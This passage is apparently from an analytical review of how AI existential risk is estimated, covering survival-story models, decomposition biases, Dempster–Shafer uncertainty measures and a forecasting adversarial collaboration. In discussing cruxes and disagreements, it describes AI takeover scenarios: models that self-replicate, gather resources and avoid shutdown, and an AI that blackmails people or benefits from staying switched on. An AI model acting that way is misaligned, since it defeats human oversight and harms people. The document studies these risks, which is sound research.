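The paper compares these four stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and a threat destroys humanity only if it gets through all four. Each percentage in the table is the chance that a story saves humanity if the stories above it have failed. The bottom row is the product of the four chances of failure.

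| Survival story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine at each of the four steps, and so by a factor of 6,561 for the risk of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of only about three. The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, and it reports a resulting risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, and the error appears to come from multiplying five probabilities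 instead of four.

Hawthorne and his co-authors think this approach puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk, because they have to explain how humanity will survive. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% to reduce the risk to 5%. Shifting the burden of proof may force optimists to produce better arguments, but it doesn't change any probability.

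Although the paper is about survival, its chain still ends in catastrophe, because all four protections have to fail. Adding another survival story can therefore only lower the estimated risk, whereas adding another requirement for survival in Soares's example raises it. Someone who answers 50% to every question would put the risk at 1.6% using Carlsmith's six premises, 6% using the four survival stories and 88% using Soares's three conditions. Their answers express the same uncertainty each time, so nearly all of this difference comes from the structure of the questions.

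The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that there may be more than four stories. For example, many superhuman AI systems might exist, and the safe ones might hold back the dangerous ones. If so, multiplying the four failure probabilities gives an upper bound on the risk. Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Dung suggested using the two kinds of model together.

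In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle and were happy to add his case as a fifth story. If it had a 50% chance of saving humanity when the others failed, it would halve every total in the table. But they doubted that the original list misses much. They compared it to listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons a friend might miss a party. It would be fairly strange if the friend stayed away for some other reason. The comparison assumes that people understand how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI about as well as they understand why their friends miss parties.

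Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observed that the framing reverses the usual starting point, since the reader first assumes that powerful AI destroys humanity and then looks for ways out. She also distinguished sudden risks from gradual ones. Gradual risks are hard to fit into any model made of steps, because there may be no single event whose probability an analyst can estimate. Cappelen and colleagues replied that their model can include slow decline because it covers thousands of years. That long period is also a reason not to compare their totals directly with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

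### What people get wrong in the laboratory

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how splitting a question changes people's answers. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. The full diagram had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students who saw it attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

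Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the named branches removed. If they had moved the probability of the missing causes into the catch-all branch, it would have received 46.8% in one group and 61.1% in the other. They gave it 14.0% and 22.7%. The students mostly failed to notice what was missing and spread its probability over the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

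This is a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of what their own model leaves out, including the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for routes outside his premises and Cappelen and colleagues' confidence that their list contains most of the ways to survive. If both lists omit more than their authors think, Carlsmith's figure is too low and the survival-story figures are too high.

Splitting can also raise an estimate, as Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked Stanford students how likely various causes of death were for a randomly chosen person who had died in the United States the previous year. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave an average of 58%, while the averages from students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32%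 to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Together, the separate estimates for natural and unnatural causes add up to 126%.

Naming the parts of a category reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook or underrate, so a long list of routes to disaster can raise a total estimate. But in a 2004 paper on typical and atypical unpacking, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unusual examples could make the whole category seem less likely. Neither result is direct evidence for the multiple-stage fallacy, because both involve splitting a category into alternatives, any one of which would be enough, while Carlsmith splits an outcome into requirements that must all be met.

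In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between two bets. One paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins 48% of the time and the single draw wins 50%. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red, which wins 52% of the time.

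These preferences suggest that people's estimates stay too close to the probability of a single draw. They overestimate the chance that many likely things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. The bets differ by only two percentage points, so the preferences show the direction of the error but little about its size.

*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports a much larger effect in political forecasts. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the next year. Their typical answer was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations, and their typical answer was 0.47%. The second event can't be more likely than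 the first, because it requires both the break and an invasion. The invasion presumably made the scenario easier to believe.

When someone's step probabilities multiply to 1% but her direct estimate of the risk is 10%, the experiments give reasons to doubt both numbers. Soares and Yudkowsky distrust the product. But the direct estimate may be too high, because people tend to overestimate the probability of a vivid story when they judge it as a whole, even if many things must all happen for it to come true, as in a story about AI deceiving its makers and taking over the world.

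None of these tasks closely resembles estimating a step in a risk pathway. Cars and marbles are familiar, and the experimenters could compare the answers with known proportions or the rules of probability. The marble draws were independent, so the task didn't test whether people update enough on earlier steps, which is the most important part of Yudkowsky's objection. The forecasters' task comes closest because it concerned an unprecedented international crisis, but it had only two steps.

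### Does splitting make people more accurate?

The results above show that splitting a question changes people's estimates. Whether it improves them seems to depend on what people are estimating. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people make 1,078 estimates on ten problems, some directly and others by estimating several parts and multiplying them. Splitting helped when the answer was an extreme and very uncertain quantity, such as a huge number that few people have any intuition for. On other problems, it often made the answers worse.

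The study may not support Carlsmith's method, even though existential risk also looks extreme and uncertain. It was about quantities, where a person who guesses one part too high may guess another too low, so some of the errors cancel. If someone lowers her estimate for every step in a chain because high probabilities make her uncomfortable, her errors all go in the same direction, and the total error grows with each step.

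In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin asked people for ranges of possible values with probabilities attached. They found little sign that splitting the problem made these judgements more accurate or better calibrated. Judgements are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

A closer test would use real sequences of events that finish within a few years, such as a bill passing through a legislature or a drug going through clinical trials. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to estimate either the steps or the final result, then score both groups. They could also check whether forecasters underestimate the probability of later steps by comparing the advance estimates with how often those steps happen once the earlier ones have. It would still be somewhat uncertain whether the results apply to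 AI, which lacks the long history that forecasters can consult for laws and drugs.

### Does one number hide what people don't know?

Another objection is that a single probability doesn't show how much its author knows, whether it was estimated directly or by multiplying the probabilities of steps. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance and much less from chance, and that probability mixes the two together. He proposes adding two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics.

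*Belief* measures the evidence for a claim, *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1, and the gap between them is ignorance. He illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one face certainly has a star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because two faces don't have one. If you assume that the hidden faces are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

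Lohn writes this as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to one. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. An expert who gives AI catastrophe 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] if she thinks she knows the odds completely, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is then 25%. She might instead mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if she has almost no evidence either way, and the Plausibility is then 99.7%. A government that cares about worst cases might treat the two answers very differently.

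Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by dividing C by C + N, which gives 25% in both cases. This method ignores the size of I and can produce strange results. For example, modest evidence for catastrophe and none against it gives the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75], which the formula converts to 100%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 62.5%. Any conversion from a triplet to a probability therefore requires an assumption about how to treat the ignorance.

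Combining experts raises a similar problem. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, based on independent evidence. If the rest of each expert's triplet is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each gives a separate reason to expect catastrophe and neither gives a reason against it. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, which discards the combinations in which the experts contradict each other and rescales the others, gives 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

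All these calculations start from the same 15% and 20%, so an analyst who knows only an expert's headline figure can't tell which one applies. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules, some of which can lead to paradoxes, is an important shortcoming. He recommends a different method, closer to averaging, for experts who have seen the same evidence. That would include Carlsmith's reviewers, who had all read his report, so treating their answers as independent evidence would count the same arguments twelve times.

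A Bayesian, who represents every uncertainty with probabilities, would reply that ordinary probability can already describe the die. Suppose you think each hidden face has an independent one-in-three chance of carrying a star. Your probability of rolling a star is then 1/3, and you should use that number if you have to bet now. If someone shows you one more face, your estimate will rise to 44% if it has a star or fall to 28% if it doesn't. Your ignorance shows in how much new information would change your estimate. Someone who had seen all six faces, two with stars and four blank, would also say 1/3, but their estimate wouldn't change.

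This reply seems right for betting and decisions, but the Bayesian had to choose the one-in-three chance for the hidden faces, and nothing on the die justifies that choice. Belief and Plausibility let people describe their evidence without making such a choice. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Lohn cites as a frequent critic of the theory, accepts that it provides a rich language for describing evidence. Lohn says his aim is better communication, and he admits that experts might be less accurate with these measures because they have had less practice.

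The method could help clarify a single disputed step. Thorstad's 0.1% for premise 3 could mean that supporters of the argument have provided almost no evidence that safe systems will be much harder to build, roughly [0.001, 0, 0.999]. Or it could mean that he has strong evidence against the claim, roughly [0.001, 0.999, 0]. Belief is 0.1% in both cases, but Plausibility is 100% in the first and 0.1% in the second. His published objections to instrumental convergence mainly support a low Belief, not a low Plausibility. Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome. Asking these as two separate questions on the review form would have shown which Thorstad meant.

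Triplets are much less useful for a whole chain. Suppose the evidence at each of six steps is independent and every step has the triplet [0.4, 0.1, 0.5]. The Belief that all six will happen is 0.4 to the sixth power, or 0.4%, and the Plausibility is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. Moderate ignorance at each step produces a range wide enough to include both Carlsmith's total and Lifland's.

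## Adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts barely persuaded each other in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The two groups may hardly have argued, however. In April and May 2023, the Institute ran a smaller study focused on argument, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

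### Two months of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested some of the concerned group, and the organisers looked for people likely to put the risk above 10%.

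The two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

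The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the two groups' medians fell from 250 to about 170, but argument seems to explain little of the drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. About as many sceptics lowered their estimates as raised them.

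These totals aren't comparable with Carlsmith's. The study counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. If AI systems took control permanently and left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous, Carlsmith's fifth premise would be true, but the outcome would not count as a catastrophe in the study. One concerned participant lowered their estimate for roughly this reason, after deciding that an AI takeover was more likely to leave survivors.

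Small changes are common in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The Institute had also chosen people who were unlikely to change their minds. The sceptics had already been through a tournament designed to spread persuasive arguments, and their forecasts were still below 1% afterwards. Their stubbornness is little guide to how people with weaker opinions would respond to the same two-month exercise.

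### Did the two sides understand each other?

To test whether the sceptics didn't know the case for AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and considered the case for AI risk mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that concerned participants saw alignment as an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make AI companies careless.

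A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the argument at the top of that group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The omission is strange because this argument mirrors the sceptics' own favourite, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares had also used the omitted argument against Carlsmith. The sceptics instead credited the concerned group with the precautionary argument that a very dangerous possibility deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The concerned group emphasised this much less, presumably because they didn't think the danger was unlikely.

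Rosenberg and colleagues call the result moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem, which seems about right. People can list someone's arguments without understanding them well, and some participants complained that the other side had misread them. But only a very large misunderstanding could explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, and the lists don't show one.

### Measuring how much a question matters

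The participants' main job was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the final risk. They looked mostly for questions that would be answered by 2030. If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, for example about how soon AI would develop dangerous abilities, the answers to the right questions should bring their estimates closer together.

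Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas and also considered suggestions from AI experts whom McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed for *Conditional Trees*. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four more. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and what their estimate of the final risk would be after a "yes". The researchers then calculated what that estimate would have to be after a "no".

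To compare questions, the study used a measure called the value of information. It starts from a person's uncertainty about the outcome, measured as entropy. For a probability p, this is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when someone is certain either way and highest at 50%. The study's published values correspond to the amount by which a person expects the answer to reduce it. With U for the catastrophe, C for a "yes" to the crux and logarithms to base 10:

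Value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

Suppose Anna puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20% and thinks a crux has a 30% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise her estimate to 34% and a "no" would lower it to 14%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%. Her entropy is 0.217 now, and it would be 0.278 after a "yes" and 0.176 after a "no", a probability-weighted average of 0.207. The value of information is the expected reduction in entropy, about 0.011. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.217, so the crux is about 5% as informative as that.

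Anna's question scores no higher than this, even though it would move her estimate by 14 points or 6, because she would still be very unsure afterwards. After a "yes" she would be more unsure than before, because 34% is closer to 50% than her original estimate. Most of the participants' questions did much worse than Anna's. Even when each person chose the question most informative for them, the median was only 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

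A question that is informative for one person may do nothing to bring two people together. For that, the study used the value of discrimination, the amount by which an answer should reduce the disagreement between them. It measures disagreement by how much each person's forecasting score would improve if they adopted the other's estimate and the other turned out to be right. For estimates a and b, the two improvements add up to

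D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))]

The value of discrimination is D today minus the average D once the answer is known. Calculating the average requires a single probability for the crux, so the study takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds, as Bates did to pool survey answers. A positive value means the two people should disagree less once the answer is known, and a negative value means they should disagree more.

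The study's leading crux asks whether an evaluator will find certain dangerous abilities in AI systems. The next table gives the answers of two participants whose expected convergence on it was the median for all 121 sceptic–concerned pairs. (Participants' names here are the study's aliases.)

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
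| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Pooling their odds gives a "yes" a 22% chance, and D then falls by 5.35% on average. The study's headline claim that one of its best cruxes would close about 5% of the disagreement comes from this figure. Rosenberg and colleagues report a fall from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, which matches a 5.35% cut. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7 points, so the gap narrows slightly less than they report.

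The expected narrowing also depends on the two people giving the crux different chances of a "yes". If they gave it the same chance, their expected disagreement could not shrink, because each person's current estimate is already the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Weighting the two possible gaps by Yael's own 31.5% instead of the pooled 22% gives an average of 22.7 points, the same as today's gap. Flint, a sceptic, gave the same question a 1% chance of a "yes", and Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%. For them, the answer should remove 23% of the disagreement.

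### The questions that would move each side

The figures below are medians within each group. Each median was calculated separately, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other.

| "Yes" by 2030 means that... | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that leading AI models could replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
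| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
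| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| AI systems kill large, growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group would change its forecast a lot, but the median sceptic would not change theirs at all. (Two of the five researchers on the list, Soares and Nanda, had reviewed Carlsmith's argument.) This question should increase the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned forecaster by about 10%, because both sides think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates. If they don't, the concerned group will become more worried and the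 sceptics' forecasts will stay the same.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants saw a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that good evidence had turned up, so they probably weren't planning just to copy their peers. These questions are poor guides to what that evidence would be, because a superforecaster can say they would worry more if other superforecasters did without saying what evidence those others would need to see.

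The sceptics wanted to know about their own peers, lethal technology, and AI systems seeking power in the real world. The concerned group cared more about progress on alignment. Research that answered one side's questions might therefore not change the other side's views, even if it was done well.

Several popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group. These included US economic growth of 4% a year, a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, and a party-political split over AI. Participants pointed out that the American economy had grown at about 4% a year in the late 1990s without advanced AI. Another question's failure looks more like a wording problem. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals, yet four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this tendency would have changed neither median. One participant thought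 such demonstrations would be too easy to produce, and another said everything depended on who was judging.

When the concerned participants spent an hour on the question about AI systems killing growing numbers of people, their median risk after a "yes" was 17%, unexpectedly lower than after a "no". In a ten-minute version of the question, the median after a "yes" was 37%. The wording may have differed and the group was small, but some participants may also have expected such deaths to make governments act.

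Participants split even more clearly over whether rapid economic growth would raise or lower the risk. The study asked about one event beyond 2030, world output growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among sceptics, and the highest sceptic estimate was below the lowest concerned one. Ten of the 22 participants said the risk would be higher if such growth happened, eight said lower and four said it wouldn't change. Some thought that growth on this scale would show how powerful AI had become, while others thought that people would have to be controlling AI quite well to get so much useful work out of it. Two people who agreed on when such growth would come could therefore still disagree more about the risk once it happened.

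Several things might explain why the best 2030 questions achieved so little. The catastrophe could still happen in the 70 years after the deadline. Sceptics also can't expect their estimates to change much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can think there is at most a 10% chance that she will ever raise her estimate to 1%, because otherwise the average of her possible future estimates would be above 0.1%. Nobody estimated the risk given several surprising answers at once, which might change people's estimates much more than any single answer.

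The two sides may also imagine different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a concerned forecaster may picture it holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a minor incident that only technically counts. They would then give different estimates of the risk if the question resolved "yes", even if they would react identically to any particular incident. More precise questions would help, though nobody can specify every detail of an event that hasn't happened.

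### What the leading crux actually asks

The question about dangerous abilities, or its ten-minute version, was the best one for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 pairs, compared with only seven for the runner-up. The question is whether METR or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without help, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". METR, known as ARC Evals at the time, tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks.

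Most of the expected convergence comes from a "no", because the concerned group would become slightly less worried if years of progress passed without an evaluator finding these abilities. A "yes" would bring the medians much closer in relative terms, narrowing the gap from 250-fold to 25-fold, because the evidence sceptics asked for would raise their median from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic gives a "yes" only a 1% chance. The two sides would remain far apart in either case.

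The concerned group also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some would be more worried, because dangerous AI would have come sooner than they expected. Others would be a little less worried, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time for people to respond. A third view was that these effects would roughly cancel out. The sceptics were more united, although one of them, James, listed several reasons not to worry: the abilities might be very weak, the question doesn't require the AI to harm anyone, and people would probably respond to the finding with better safeguards.

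The wording makes it harder to tell what would satisfy the question. The question is in one respect easier to satisfy than the study's summaries suggest. The summaries describe AI that can replicate autonomously, but the question requires only that a model can devise effective strategies for doing so. A model that produced a workable plan but failed to carry it out might meet the requirement for the first ability.

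Other parts are harder to satisfy. An evaluator has to reach the conclusion, so an AI agent breaking out of a test environment or attacking another company's computers wouldn't be enough on its own. A model that tried to prevent its own shutdown in a laboratory test would show only part of the third ability, since it might fail outside the laboratory and might be unable to copy itself or pay for computing power. Partial results like these could still change people's minds before 2030, but the participants gave estimates only for all three abilities together.

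Such criteria can also vary a lot in difficulty. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study thought one of its detailed criteria was much harder than those listed beside it, because the largest models run on specialised hardware and a human team would need several engineers to do the same thing. Whether an announcement about "self-replicating AI" resolves this crux depends on which of the three abilities the evaluator tested, and where.

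### Which later steps divide them

If the next few years explain little of the disagreement, most of it must concern what happens later. Both groups agreed that capable AI is likely to arrive. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields. The Good Judgment panel was similarly less sceptical about Carlsmith's first premise than about the later ones.

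The two groups differ widely about what follows. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics saying never. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that robotics would progress slowly and that companies would take years to adopt new systems. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned group replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that a system could act in the physical world by paying or blackmailing people.

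How often dangerous goals arise is probably the most important of the other differences. The groups' estimates of extinction by 2100 depended heavily on its cause:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

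These ratios should be more similar if the two sides disagreed only about how powerful AI will become or how hard it is to kill eight billion people. They agree much more closely when the motive to cause harm comes from a person.

Blake made the sceptics' case about motives. He argued that an AI could have any number of goals, but few would require it to hunt down every last human. He compared this to how people treat cockroaches, killing the ones in their kitchens and ignoring the rest. Others argued that violence is risky and takes a lot of resources, and that a system trained on human writing would pick up human values.

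The concerned group thought the comparison with cockroaches didn't remove the danger, because people have wiped out many species they had nothing against. Xander pointed out that an AI could find other uses for the atoms on the Earth's surface, including the ones people depend on. Stella argued that giving a system a modest goal may not help, since it could still benefit from extra resources or from staying switched on, and somebody will eventually build a system with an unlimited goal. This repeats the dispute between Carlsmith and Garfinkel about premise 3, with little new evidence on either side.

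The groups also seem to disagree about how hard it would be to kill everyone, and another question gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. Comparing these with the final estimates for existential catastrophe suggests that, after a disaster on that scale, the concerned group would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 63% and the sceptics at about 12%. On a log scale, this last step would account for roughly a third of the gap in total risk. The calculation is crude, because dividing medians from different questions gives only an approximation and humanity could die out more slowly. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be about whether such a disaster would happen, rather than whether anyone would survive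 it.

The sceptics were also more confident in society's response. They expected visible problems to lead to regulation, better safeguards or a shutdown, as has happened with other dangerous technologies. The concerned group saw companies and governments racing one another and taking too few precautions. Events may change this difference more easily than the other later ones, because it was the only one of them on which several participants changed their views during the study. Three concerned people lowered their estimates after seeing how officials and the public reacted to GPT-4.

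### Why the gap shrinks over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. Besides extinction, the set included AI halving the world's population and AI reducing average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The concerned group gave a median 40% chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave a median of 30%.

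| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, the same as the concerned group's, although the sceptics' direct answer implies 30%. Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole period, so the true difference between the groups over the whole period could be smaller than it looks.

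Widening the set of outcomes narrows the gap between the two groups' forecasts more than lengthening the period does, so Rosenberg and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the two sides expect similar trouble at different times. The concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 170 times the sceptics'. For any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100, the ratio is less than five, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it to 1.3. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 2%.

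The agreement about the next thousand years is also fairly weak evidence that the two groups share a view of AI. Nobody has a forecasting record over such a period, and many participants said that even their estimates for 2100 were very rough. A sceptic might give 20% to the years after 2200 because he has a particular danger in mind, or because he has no idea what will happen and 800 years is a long time. Either way, the groups still differ greatly in practice, since someone who expects the danger after 2200 has much less reason to act now. However, some sceptics said that a 1% risk this century was already far too high.

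### Trust in arguments with many steps

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that the two groups disagreed partly about how to make forecasts in general. Some of this was the dispute over base rates. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out after people reached most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

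Each side also thought the other's outcome needed a long chain of events. Sceptics said many things must go wrong before humanity goes extinct, and three named this as their main disagreement with the other group. Teshi, a concerned participant, described the opposite habit of listing everything that must go right and multiplying those probabilities. Carlsmith's chain and Soares's example differ in the same way.

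Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the study looked only at AI. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects, they have a general method, which may be good or bad, but if they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

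Another reader thought the difference might come from the positions themselves. Nobody has built an AI that outperforms people at everything, and no technology has ever come close to killing everyone. A sceptic can simply point to this record, but someone who expects the future to differ has to explain why, and that explanation will naturally have several steps. On this view, the same people might argue in the other style if they changed their minds about the risk.

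The first reader accepted this as the likely explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. If people with excellent forecasting records aren't persuaded by such an argument, that is a strong sign that it isn't one of the exceptions. The reader also suspected that the concerned side had more to lose, since people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right.

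The point about forecasting records is weaker than it sounds, because several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-range questions, and the sceptics failed to persuade them too. It is also not obvious which side's argument has more steps. Wesley, a concerned participant, summarised the case in one sentence: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. A sceptic can find many unstated steps in that sentence, but the claim that people will keep control of such a system for centuries also has unstated steps.

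The explanation based on precedent can be tested. If it is right, the concerned participants should be no fonder of long arguments than the sceptics are in debates where precedent supports the concerned participants' view. The Institute has suggested studying whether the difference appears on subjects other than AI, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.

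## Conditional questions and argument maps as ways to locate disagreement

The sceptics and the concerned forecasters looked for cruxes by arguing with each other for two months. The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find cruxes without a debate. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people one at a time and asked which events would change their estimate of the risk, and by how much. Other researchers have tried to recover the same kind of structure from what people have already written or said.

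### From an interview to a tree

A conditional tree starts from someone's current estimate of a risk and branches at events that would change it. Each branch ends with the estimate the person would hold if everything along that branch had happened. The tree looks like an event tree, but its events don't have to cause the catastrophe or be necessary for it. In Carlsmith's chain, a "no" at any step ends the pathway, while in a conditional tree, a "no" leads to a different estimate, usually a lower one.

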